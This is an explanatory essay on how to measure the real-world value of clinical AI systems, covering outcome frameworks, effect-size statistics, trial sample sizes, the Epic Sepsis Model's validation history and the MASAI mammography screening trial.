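# Measuring the value of clinical AI in use: patient outcomes, patient satisfaction and cost over time

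## What value means for a clinical AI system

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that has learned patterns from medical data and that doctors, nurses and hospitals use to care for patients. Common kinds include image readers and early-warning systems. Image readers analyse scans, slides and photographs. In breast screening, for example, the software marks a suspicious area on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and gives the radiologist a score for how likely cancer is. Early-warning systems monitor hospital patients' records and alert staff when someone seems likely to deteriorate. A nurse might get an alert that a patient's pulse, temperature and blood tests together suggest sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

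Language models, the technology behind chatbots, made the other two kinds possible. Some are used for decision support, which gives clinicians predictions, warnings or recommendations about a patient. Early-warning systems are an older form of decision support. For example, when a family doctor writes up a visit, the software can check the draft and warn that the dose is too high for a child of that weight. Ambient AI scribes listen to the consultation and draft the clinical note, which the doctor corrects and signs.

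A company can test most clinical AI systems before they affect patients by running them on stored data, such as old scans whose diagnosis doctors already know. Post-deployment evaluation studies a system in routine care to determine whether care is worth more with the system than without it, which is harder to establish.

What counts as value depends on the job the AI does. Hendrix, Veenstra and colleagues, in *Assessing the Economic Value of Clinical Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish AI that creates new clinical possibilities, AI that extends clinical expertise and AI that automates clinicians' work. The same mammogram software can extend expertise in a town with no breast specialist and automate work in a city hospital, where it replaces a second radiologist. The town would hope to find cancers earlier, though Hendrix and colleagues warn of overuse when AI extends expertise. The hospital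 would hope for the same results with fewer hours of work, though they warn that clinicians may lose skills when AI automates their work.

### Outcomes relative to cost

The usual definition of value in health care comes from Michael Porter of Harvard Business School, whose *What Is Value in Health Care?* (2010) defined it as "the health outcomes achieved per dollar spent". The cost is the total cost of caring for a patient's condition from beginning to end, so a hospital that looks only at one department's budget can easily misjudge it. For example, mammogram software that saves radiologists' time but sends more healthy women for biopsies lowers the radiology department's costs but may raise the total cost of breast care. Porter also points out that the best way to reduce total cost is often to spend more on some services so that patients need less of others. A study's perspective is whose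 costs and savings it counts (the hospital's, the insurer's, the patient's or society's). Economists often express the result as a cost-effectiveness ratio, the extra cost per extra unit of health.

Porter arranges outcomes in three tiers. For breast cancer, the top tier covers survival, remission, the patient's ability to function and whether she keeps her breast. The second covers the time to remission and the burdens of treatment, such as infection, nausea and depression. The third covers how well health lasts, including recurrence and illnesses that the treatment causes years later. An AI image reader could plausibly affect all three. Finding a cancer early may allow gentler treatment, while a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary biopsy and weeks of worry. Because many of these effects appear only with time, Porter argues that the only accurate way to measure value is to follow patients'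 outcomes and costs over the long run.

This scheme does not include accuracy on stored data. Developers usually express accuracy as sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the software flags), specificity (the share of people without it whom the software does not flag) or the area under the curve (the chance that the software scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it). These measures describe the software's answers, and calculating them changes no patient's treatment. An accurate answer can improve someone's health only if a clinician sees it, believes it and does something they would not otherwise have done, and the treatment that follows works.

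The Epic Sepsis Model, an early-warning system used at more than half of US hospitals, shows the limits of accuracy figures, even those from real patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent check in which the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital. A hospital would be right to worry about these results, but neither they nor far better ones would show how many patients lived or died because of the alerts.

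*Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) compares today's medical AI with clinical trials that were criticized in the 1990s for measuring substances in the blood when the goal was to prevent deaths from heart disease. Researchers call such stand-ins surrogate endpoints. Kaul and Khurshid argue that AI research also relies on surrogate endpoints, and that this affects how developers build the models. Among the general-purpose medical models they compare, the large language models were trained on publications, guidelines, exam questions and sometimes patient notes. Only much smaller models, trained on coded health records, had learned from data that link a patient's treatment to what happened afterwards. This is a position paper that argues one side, but the distinction between predicting well and treating well does not depend on the rest of its argument.

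### Structure, process and outcome

The vocabulary for sorting measurements of care comes from the physician Avedis Donabedian's 1966 article *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (reprinted as Donabedian, 2005), which describes three things an assessor can look at: structure, process and outcome. Structure is the setting, such as equipment, staff qualifications and organisation. Process is what clinicians do, including the history they take, the tests they order and the treatment they choose. Outcome is what happens to the patient, including recovery, restored function and survival. For an early-warning system, the software and the team that responds to its alerts are structure, giving antibiotics sooner is process, and survival is outcome.

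Donabedian called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of care but described several problems with using them. Many things besides care affect outcomes, and some outcomes take decades to appear. Survival is a poor measure for a condition that disables people but does not kill them. A bad outcome also does not show where the care went wrong. Process measures, which record what staff did, are available sooner and point to a cause, but they matter only as far as the process leads to health. Donabedian preferred to think of process and outcomes as an unbroken chain, in which each intermediate end is a means to the next.

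Most studies of process rely on the clinical record, and Donabedian asked whether an assessor who reads it is rating the care or the record. His question matters for ambient scribes because they change the record. If notes become fuller after a clinic adopts a scribe, an audit of those notes will probably show better care, even if the doctors examined and treated patients just as before.

*The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) divides the chain into six ordered levels, and *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) adapts them to AI. For software that reads mammograms, the levels are as follows.

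| Level | What researchers measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical | Whether the software works reliably | The same scan gets the same score twice |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Whether its answers are right | Share of known cancers that it marks on old scans |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Whether the clinician's judgement changes | Radiologists' results with and without it |
| 4. Treatment | Whether patients' management changes | Number of women who have a biopsy |
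| 5. Patient outcome | Whether patients fare better | Deaths from breast cancer, quality of life |
| 6. Society | Whether the benefit justifies the cost | Cost per year of healthy life gained |

Fryback and Thornbury held that success at each lower level is necessary but not sufficient for success at higher levels. A three-level version is enough for most purposes: accuracy, then process measures, then patient-important outcomes, which are results that patients feel or care about directly, such as death, disability, symptoms, hospital admission or quality of life.

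The ladder has two weaknesses when applied to AI. First, it assumes that a test helps by changing what a doctor thinks. Software that replaces a second radiologist can add value without changing any diagnosis, if patients do as well as before and the work costs less. Second, the line between process and outcome is disputed. Abulibdeh and colleagues class workflow efficiency as a process measure, while Porter argues that the time a patient waits for a diagnosis or for recovery is itself an outcome, because delay causes anxiety and sometimes harm. Porter seems right about patients' waiting time, but that argument doesn't cover the minutes a radiologist saves on each scan unless some patient gets an answer sooner.

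### The size of an effect

Showing that a system changed an outcome requires a comparison, and the best comparison is a randomised trial. Randomisation assigns the system to patients, clinicians or clinics by chance, so the groups tend to be alike in everything else that affects health, including things nobody has measured. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains that randomisation also lets statisticians calculate how likely it is that a difference between the groups merely reflects chance.

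Suppose a hospital group runs a trial of an early-warning system with 10,000 patients in each group. Without the system, 400 patients (4%) die. With it, 300 (3%) die. This result can be stated as an effect size in several ways, which leave quite different impressions. A second hypothetical trial, in which a common event falls from 80% to 60%, shows where these measures differ.

| Measure | Calculation for the first trial | 4% falls to 3% | 80% falls to 60% |
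|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 4% − 3% | 1 percentage point | 20 percentage points |
| Relative risk | 3% ÷ 4% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Odds ratio | (3 ÷ 97) ÷ (4 ÷ 96) | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Number needed to treat | 1 ÷ 0.01 | 100 | 5 |

The relative risk (or risk ratio) is the same in both trials, so a press release could truthfully announce a 25% reduction in each. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, use this pair of trials to show that nobody can judge a relative risk without knowing how common the event was beforehand. They describe the fall from 4% to 3% as the less important one, but add that importance depends on the outcome and on what people value. A reduction of one patient in a hundred matters a great deal if the event is death, but hardly at all if it is a repeat blood test.

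Odds are the number of people who have an event divided by the number who do not. The odds ratio is almost the same as the relative risk when events are rare, but differs more from it as events become more common. A reader who mistook the 0.38 in the last column for a relative risk would think events had fallen by 62%, when they had fallen by a quarter. Higgins and colleagues say that this mistake is quite common in published work.

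The number needed to treat is the reciprocal of the risk difference, and it is the easiest of these measures to relate to cost. Here the hospital must use the system for 100 patients to prevent one death. If the system costs ten dollars a patient, preventing one death costs a thousand dollars, not counting the staff time spent answering alerts.

Relative measures are useful because they tend to change less than absolute ones when a result is applied to a population with a different baseline risk, according to *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a 2025 guideline that therefore recommends reporting both. In the reviews that *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* brings together, only 8% to 20% of trials reported both, and the absolute measure was usually the one missing.

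A trial can only estimate an effect, and a confidence interval is the range of effect sizes compatible with the data, conventionally at the 95% level. In the trial of 20,000 patients, the interval for the risk difference runs from about 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, so the true number needed to treat could reasonably be anywhere between 66 and 204. With 1,000 patients in each group and the same death rates, the interval would run from a 2.6-point reduction in the death rate to a 0.6-point increase. That trial would show neither that the system works nor that it has no effect.

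Most trials aim to show superiority, meaning that the new arrangement is better. Others aim to show non-inferiority, meaning that it is not worse by more than a margin the researchers fix in advance. Non-inferiority trials suit AI that automates work, where the hope is for equal health at lower cost. Suppose software replaces a second doctor, serious complications rise from 4.0% to 4.1% of patients, and the researchers had decided to tolerate a rise of up to one percentage point. With 10,000 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.45 points better to 0.65 points worse. This is within the margin, so the software counts as non-inferior. With 1,000 in each group, the interval would extend to 1.8 points worse, and the trial could not show non-inferiority.

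The choice of margin therefore matters a great deal, because a generous one makes the test easy to pass. The choice of outcome matters too. A trial may show that radiologists with AI find no fewer cancers than two radiologists without it, but showing that no more women die would take many more patients and years.

### Satisfaction, experience and health

Patients can give three kinds of information about their care that studies often fail to distinguish. Patient satisfaction is how well care met the patient's expectations, usually scored on a short survey. Reported experience is the patient's account of what happened, such as whether the doctor listened, whether someone explained the new medicine, and how long the wait was. Reported health is the patient's account of their own condition, such as pain, mobility or mood. Researchers measure it with standard questionnaires such as the EQ-5D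 and the SF-36.

Health outcomes, reported experience and satisfaction can easily change independently of one another. When a doctor uses an ambient scribe, a patient with a bad knee may notice that the doctor looks at them instead of the keyboard for the whole visit. The patient then reports a better experience, and perhaps higher satisfaction, but the knee hurts as much as before. Satisfaction is the hardest of the three to interpret because it depends on what the patient expected, so two people who had the same visit can score it differently.

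Whether a good patient experience belongs in the numerator of value is disputed. Porter lists satisfaction among the many conflicting goals that have distracted health care from value. The Health Foundation's reply, *Good outcomes?*, argues that patients do not separate the experience of care from its results, so a bad birth experience is a bad outcome even when mother and baby are physically unharmed. Donabedian listed satisfaction among the outcomes that are hard to measure, but put the acceptability of care to the patient under process. For evaluating AI, the practical answer is probably to count experience as something that matters to patients but report it separately from health, since a gain in one is not evidence of a gain in the other.

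### How little researchers have measured

There is little evidence on the upper rungs of the ladder for the devices that regulators have authorised. The broadest count covers the United States. Abulibdeh and colleagues (August 2026) combined all the AI devices listed up to 5 December 2025 in the public database of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, and in a catalogue kept by the American College of Radiology. After removing duplicates, they counted 1,357 devices, 78% of them for radiology.

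They then looked for evidence in three steps. First, they ran an automated search of PubMed, the main index of medical papers, combining device and company names with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". Next, a program collected trial identifiers from the summary pages that the FDA publishes for devices. Finally, they matched those identifiers to published papers, and reviewers read the trials' registry entries by hand.

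Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) were linked to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results in the registry, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Three (0.2%) had a trial of patient-centred outcomes, the census's term for outcomes that correspond closely to patient-important outcomes. The main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate in 28 of the 34 trials and a process measure in three. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials, and only nine trials enrolled more than 500 people.

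The rules explain much of this. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, under which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This does not require a new clinical trial, and the older product may never have had one. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that insurers pay for cleared devices regardless of outcome evidence, and that the company may have replaced the tested version by the time a trial ends.

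The figure of three has limits, though. The census finds trials mainly through links on FDA pages, some of which were not available in full. It can therefore miss studies by independent researchers in other countries, including work of the same kind as MASAI and PRAIM, two European studies of AI in breast screening that Antonissen and colleagues single out as high-level evidence from real practice. The census also sorted trials by their primary endpoint, so a trial that recorded deaths as a secondary result would not count among the three. It has no comparison group of devices without AI, whose record may be little better. For some products, such as software that removes noise from an image, a mortality trial would be an odd requirement.

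Reviews that searched the literature directly find more evidence, but much of it is at the lower levels. Antonissen and colleagues examined 173 radiology products with the European CE mark, using papers up to March 2023. Two thirds had at least one peer-reviewed paper, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. Only 31% had evidence at level 3 or above, and level 3 requires only a change in radiologists' judgement. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 review, found that 13 of 20 studies reported process measures, four documented clinical actions and none measured patients' health, even though several had enrolled thousands of people in working clinics.

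Cancer care is similar. *Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification, treatment response*, a 2026 review of colorectal cancer, covered 17 clinical tasks and found no prospective evidence of impact for 16 of them. For the other, a hospital had introduced a prediction model together with a package of extra care around surgery, and nobody could separate the effects of the two. This is the problem of attribution, which means showing that the system caused a change that would not have happened without it.

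The lack of a linked trial does not prove that a device fails. Some of the 1,323 devices without one may well be saving lives, and some may have public trials that the census missed. Manufacturers may also hold unpublished studies, and the FDA receives reports of faults and injuries through channels that are partly closed to the public. A hospital deciding whether to buy one of these devices has to search for a public trial itself, and may find none.

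## Why an accurate model may not help patients

A hospital that finds no trial of a system can still estimate how much the system could plausibly help patients. An early-warning system on a general ward, for example, first has to flag a patient who is going to deteriorate. A nurse or doctor then has to see the flag, find time to go to the bedside and choose the right treatment, and the treatment has to work.

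### The chain in numbers

In an invented example, a hospital admits 1,000 patients, of whom 50 will deteriorate. The model flags 40 of those 50 (80%). Staff respond in time to 60% of these flags, so 24 patients get early treatment. Early treatment cuts their death rate by 6 percentage points, preventing 1.44 deaths on average.

| Scenario | Calculation | Lives saved per 1,000 admissions |
|---|---|---|
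| Starting point | 50 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.06 | 1.44 |
| Model flags 90% | 50 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.06 | 1.62 |
| Staff respond to 80% of flags | 50 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.06 | 1.92 |
| Model flags everyone who will deteriorate | 50 × 1.00 × 0.60 × 0.06 | 1.80 |
| Model flags 90%, but staff respond to only 50% | 50 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.06 | 1.35 |

Raising detection from 80% to 90% would give a developer a good result to publish, but the hospital would save more lives by responding faster to the old model's alerts. This would be true even if the new model detected every patient.

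Careful staff can still have a 60% response rate, for example if nurses see 90% of the flags, have time to act on 80% of those they see, and do the right thing in 83% of those cases.

The last row shows why a hospital can't treat the steps as independent. The usual way to detect more cases with the same model is to lower the score that triggers an alert, which also flags more patients who are fine. If the extra false alarms push the response rate from 60% to below about 53%, the more sensitive setting saves fewer lives. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day ICU mortality prediction* (2026) gives figures for the trade-off between finding more cases and flagging more patients. To find 90% of the intensive care patients who died within 30 days, staff would have had to review 37 of every 100 patients. Reviewing only 10 of every 100 would have found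 52% of the deaths. On a second set of records, finding 90% of the deaths would have required reviewing 75 of every 100 patients, and reviewing 10 would have found 34%.

The example also assumes that, without the flag, staff would have missed all 24 patients. If staff were already treating half of them, the system saves only 0.72 lives. Accuracy figures do not account for this, because a flag counts as correct whether or not the doctor had already noticed the patient.

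### What limited time does to the benefit

*A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (Jung, Kashyap and colleagues, 2020) simulated a chain of this kind for a workflow that Stanford Hospital was designing. A model estimated each new patient's risk of dying within 12 months. A high score would prompt the medical team to offer advance care planning, a conversation about what care the patient would want if they became too ill to say. To test the model, an experienced palliative care nurse read patients' charts and judged whether each patient's death within a year would be a surprise. The model matched the nurse's answers well, with an area under the curve of 0.86.

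The researchers then put a dollar value on each possible result, using health spending in the six months after discharge. A patient who needed the conversation cost $28,613 with it and $37,085 without it, so a correct flag that led to a conversation saved $8,472. A patient who did not need it cost $14,970 with it and $11,646 without it, so a false flag that led to a conversation wasted $3,324. At those costs, the conversation saves money on average when the patient's chance of needing it is above about 28%.

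In the best case every correct flag led to a conversation. The researchers simulated 5,000 days on the ward to see how much of that benefit would survive ordinary constraints:

- With time for one conversation a day, the hospital got just under half of it.
- If a conversation took two days on average to complete, some patients went home first and the benefit fell to about 75%. At four days it fell to 62.5%.
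- With room for three conversations a day, a two-day average and 10% of patients declining, about two thirds remained.

The model was equally accurate in every run, and the best remedy was unrelated to it. An outpatient service that reached half of the patients the ward had missed did more good than enabling the ward to hold one more conversation a day, regardless of how many it could already hold.

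The dollar values are the weakest part of this study, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they used spending for convenience. The savings come from trial data collected in 2002 and 2003. Spending is also a poor measure of benefit here, because a patient who dies soon after discharge costs less than one who lives. The finding about capacity is more reliable, since it depends mainly on how many conversations happen.

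### How large a trial would have to be

The 1.44 lives in the invented example would matter a great deal to the patients concerned, but a trial would struggle to detect them. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of patients needed in each arm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the death rate without the system and p₂ is the death rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 95% confidence level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the trial detects the effect if it is real.

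Suppose 2.0% of the hospital's patients die. Saving 1.44 lives per 1,000 patients would lower the rate to 1.856%. The numerator is then 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0182), or about 0.297, and the denominator is 0.00144 squared, or about 0.0000021. The trial would need about 143,000 patients in each arm.

Because the formula squares the difference, small changes in the chain have a large effect on the size of the trial. With the better response rate, which saves 1.92 lives, about 80,000 patients per arm would be enough. If staff were already treating half of the flagged patients, the trial would need about 583,000 per arm. A trial that assigned whole wards would need still more patients, because patients on the same ward tend to resemble one another.

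Researchers can reduce the number of admissions needed by running the model for everyone and randomising only the patients it flags, so that staff see the alert for half of them. Suppose the model flags 200 of every 1,000 patients, 12 of the 20 deaths occur among those 200, and the system lowers the death rate in this group from 6% to 5.28%. The trial then needs about 16,000 flagged patients per arm, which requires roughly 81,000 admissions per arm. That is far fewer than 143,000 but still beyond most hospitals.

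This partly explains why so few of the devices on the US market have a trial that measured patients' outcomes. It also limits what trials in outpatient clinics can show about deaths, which are rarer there. That includes the trial of AI Consult, a decision-support tool in Kenya.

### The Epic Sepsis Model, then and now

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), an independent study from the University of Michigan, found that the Epic Sepsis Model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of them with sepsis, and found an area under the curve of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Of every 1,000 stays, about 70 involved sepsis. The model raised alerts for 180 patients, including 23 of those 70. Staff who followed up every alert would have examined about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

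Many of the alerts also gave clinicians little new information. Andrew Wong, the study's first author, told MedCity News (2021) that the model had "minimal benefit above usual clinical practice". One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and a doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection.

Epic's own figures were much better, partly because it defined sepsis differently, by billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes were too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. Results also varied a lot between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside checks of the first version gave areas under the curve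 from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes it as a different type of model, which Epic trains on each hospital's own patients using an international clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. For the cases the new version caught, the typical alert came 1.4 to 7.1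 hours before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, depending on the site.

So the new version tells staff more that they don't already know, but at Michigan it still raised about seven false alarms for each true one. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient can trigger alerts repeatedly. If staff had evaluated every score above the threshold, they would have checked between 24 and 69 scores for each one that came within four hours before sepsis. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts, for example for eight hours, and checking the model locally. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or raise many more false alarms.

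The 60% also leaves out patients who had sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. At Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so counting them as missed would lower the share caught to about 42%.

By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. The 2026 study measured predictions, so evaluations of early-warning systems in use are needed to find out whether more patients survive.

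### Estimating the benefit before buying

Some hospitals assess whether a model is likely to help patients before they buy it. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford Health Care looks for fair, useful and reliable AI models (FURM). In the first stage, assessors define the problem, simulate the workflow, project the costs and interview staff and patient representatives about ethical conflicts. In the second, they work out the practical details of deployment. In the third, they plan how to measure the model's effect, beginning with a silent period when it runs but nobody sees its output. The model then goes into live use, which Stanford may randomise.

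The simulation combines the model's accuracy with the capacity of the staff who would act on it. It expresses the benefit in a unit suited to the case, such as days in hospital for a model that predicts readmission. The first six assessments had the following results.

| Proposed use | Patients affected a year | Financial projection | Moved towards implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for peripheral arterial disease (narrowed arteries, usually in the legs) | About 1,400 | Sustainable | Yes |
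| Estimating calcium in heart arteries from CT scans | About 5,800 | Sustainable | No |
| Avoiding emergency visits by cancer patients | About 700 | Needs outside support | No |
| Finding heart attacks in the emergency department | About 150 | Needs outside support | No |
| Improving inpatient documentation and billing codes | About 35,000 | Sustainable | Yes |
| Identifying sepsis that begins in hospital | About 2,700 | Needs outside support | No |

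The projects were stopped largely because of problems in the later links of the chain. The cancer project needed full-time nurses to contact patients, and the heart attack project would have reached too few people to justify its cost. Stopping projects for such reasons is useful, given that Callahan and colleagues put the cost of integrating a single model into a workflow at more than $200,000.

Stanford can measure a model's accuracy, staff capacity and most of the costs. The effect of the treatment on patients is much harder to measure, so assessors have to estimate it from earlier studies and expert opinion. They also take values from interviews with the people who proposed the system, who may have developed it or be trying to sell it. The column of patients affected counts everyone the system would reach, whether or not they would benefit. Its largest entry is for a documentation tool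 that, according to Stanford's ethical review, could raise patients' bills. Leaders of the hospital and the medical school then decide which projects to recommend. The 2024 paper gives no results from the two projects that went ahead, so it doesn't show whether the projections were accurate.

### Broader definitions of value

Declan and Taylor (2026), in *Integrating mission-aligned value with cost to assess the economic impact of AI*, criticise most economic analyses of health care AI for focusing mainly on cost. Their alternative, Total Mission Value, has five domains: patient care, staff experience, operations, economics, and education and research. They drew these from the mission statements of health care organisations, a business scorecard and a widely used set of health care goals.

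Their worked example is a hypothetical scorecard for an ambient scribe. A hospital would measure patient care with survey questions, such as whether the doctor listens carefully, and staff experience by tracking burnout and the time doctors spend on notes after hours. Operations would cover time in the record system and the number of visits. Economics would cover revenue, rejected insurance claims and staff turnover, and education would cover trainees' skills.

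A hospital could measure all of these, but none is a measure of patients' health. The economic measures are all from the hospital's perspective, although the domain is supposed to include what patients pay. If the scribe leads doctors to bill more for the same visit, the scorecard counts the extra revenue as a gain, even though insurers and patients pay it. Declan and Taylor list this as an ethical concern. They also say that Total Mission Value is not a single score, and they leave the weighting of different groups' priorities to future work. The scorecard therefore gives a hospital no guidance on how to weigh its revenue against its patients' bills.

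Two position papers from 2026 propose changing what researchers measure. Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train and test medical AI on records of what happened to real patients after treatment, from both randomised experiments and observational databases. Eventually, they want AI to help write clinical guidelines, not only read them. Their proposal addresses the last step in helping a patient, which is whether the recommended treatment works. Randomised data can show this fairly directly. Observational data are much harder to use because doctors tend to give stronger treatments to sicker patients, who may then die more often even if the treatment helps. Even good treatment advice won't help patients if clinicians don't have time to follow it.

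Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, start from 28 cases of AI in use, in health care and other fields, where test scores gave a poor picture of usefulness. One was an algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for health need and enrolled too few Black patients. Another was the Epic model, though they wrongly describe its 18% alert rate as consisting entirely of false alerts. They define utility as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal:

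U = C(after) − C(before)

C is a list of measurements, such as decision quality, safety and skills retained. Researchers would report it separately for each group of people and over time. For a sepsis model, a nurse's goal might be to treat the right patients early, and a patient's might be to survive.

The subtraction counts the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime, such as extra nurses on the ward, as effects of the software. Mondal and Bhardwaj also allow a different baseline, the person's unassisted ability at the same point in time. This avoids much of the problem but requires someone to keep working without the tool. For most outcomes that matter to patients, measuring that baseline requires a controlled trial, with the sample size that involves.

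### Who sets the weights

All of these approaches eventually require weighing different kinds of benefit against each other. In another invented example, a hospital can afford one of two systems and rates each from −10 to 10. The early-warning system gets 6 for patient care and −4 for staff experience, because of its false alarms. The scribe gets 1 for patient care and 7 for staff experience. If the hospital gives patient care 60% of the weight and staff experience 40%, the scribe wins by 3.4 to 2.0. If it gives patient care 75%, the early-warning system wins by 3.5 to 2.5. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the people who choose the weights decide which system the hospital buys.

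Mondal and Bhardwaj would keep the measurements separate for this reason, and they think adding them up conceals harm. That seems right for reporting results, but a hospital with one budget still has to choose how to spend it.

Choosing an alert threshold also means weighing true alarms against false ones. Acting whenever a patient's risk is above 10% implies that the benefit of one true alarm equals the harm of nine false ones, while a threshold of 20% implies that it equals the harm of four. The new sepsis model at Michigan gives seven false alarms for each true one, so it is worth having by the first standard but not by the second. A measure called net benefit applies these weights to the false alarms and subtracts them from the true ones. Singh, Shah and Vickers, in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, adapt it to hospitals that lack the staff to act on every alert.

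*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends that researchers choose the threshold before the analysis, after talking to clinical experts and patient focus groups. Patients belong in that discussion because a missed case harms them, while false alarms mainly burden nurses and doctors, so the two groups may well want different thresholds.

### Gains for staff

A nurse could fairly object that the chain treats staff only as a means of getting treatment to patients. If a scribe spares doctors from working in the evenings, it has done some good even if no patient lives longer. Declan and Taylor take this view, and their staff domain covers everyone who works for the organisation, including people who never see a patient. The size of the trials needed also supports it. Hospitals buy scheduling software without first proving that it reduces deaths, and requiring a trial of 286,000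 patients for every tool that makes work easier would rule out nearly all of them.

This argument seems sound, but a hospital that accepts it also has to count the losses to staff. In the 2021 study, about 157 of every 180 patients who triggered a sepsis alert did not have sepsis, and following up each of them would have taken staff time. The hospital also needs some assurance that patients do no worse, which is hard to get. With a 2% death rate, a non-inferiority trial with a margin of half a percentage point would need about 12,300 patients per arm. But that margin allows five extra deaths per 1,000 patients, more than three times as many as the early-warning system in the first example would prevent. Ruling out a harm as small as 1.44 deaths per 1,000 would take about 148,000 patients per arm. For an AI scribe, it would be cheaper to check a sample of notes against the recorded visits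 for wrong doses and missing symptoms.

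## Randomised trials: how large are the effects on health?

Only a few clinical AI systems have been tested in trials that measured patient outcomes, but three of those trials are large. They enrolled about 143,000 people in total, in Swedish breast screening, Chinese stroke wards and Taiwanese hospitals. Because the trials were randomised, a difference too large to be chance must come from something the researchers changed. In the Chinese trial they changed more than the software, so any difference there may not be due to the software alone.

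### Breast screening: the MASAI trial

In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers led from Lund University randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's public screening programme to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other group, software first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

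The radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading and found more cancers. Among the first 80,033 women, they found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI, compared with 5.1 without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that this difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.052), so at that stage the trial showed only that detection had not fallen. Among all the women in the trial, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, a rise of 29%, or about one extra cancer found for every 700 women screened.

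*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) uses interval cancers as its main outcome, because detecting more cancers does not prove that anyone is healthier. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They tend to be aggressive, and a better screening test should leave fewer of them. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or one fewer interval cancer for about every 4,800 women screened.

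Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, 82 against 93, and others have repeated the figure. It correctly describes the trial's results but is weak evidence of AI's effect. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, or from roughly 0.7 fewer to 0.3 more per 1,000 women. If reading mammograms with and without AI were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten.

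The trial could still succeed because it was a non-inferiority trial. The researchers had set a margin of 20%, so the upper end of the interval had to stay below 1.20, and it reached 1.18. By the same arithmetic, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed it above the margin. The trial supports the conclusion that AI-supported reading is unlikely to be much worse than reading by two radiologists, and it takes a little over half the work. This is valuable where radiologists are scarce, although whether it saves money depends on the price of the software.

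Lund University also reports fewer interval cancers of the dangerous kinds, including 27% fewer of the aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive, and the numbers are small. A rough interval for the ratio of aggressive cancers runs from 0.49 to 1.08.

The trial did find significantly higher sensitivity with AI (80.5%) than without it (73.8%), with the same specificity of 98.5%. Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening found, so it rises when screening finds more cancers, even if just as many women are diagnosed afterwards. Most of the rise came from these extra cancers found at screening. Cancers found at screening and interval cancers together came to about 7.9 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without. Because the groups were randomised, they should have started with about the same number of cancers, so the control group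 probably had about one more woman per 1,000 with a cancer that had not yet been found.

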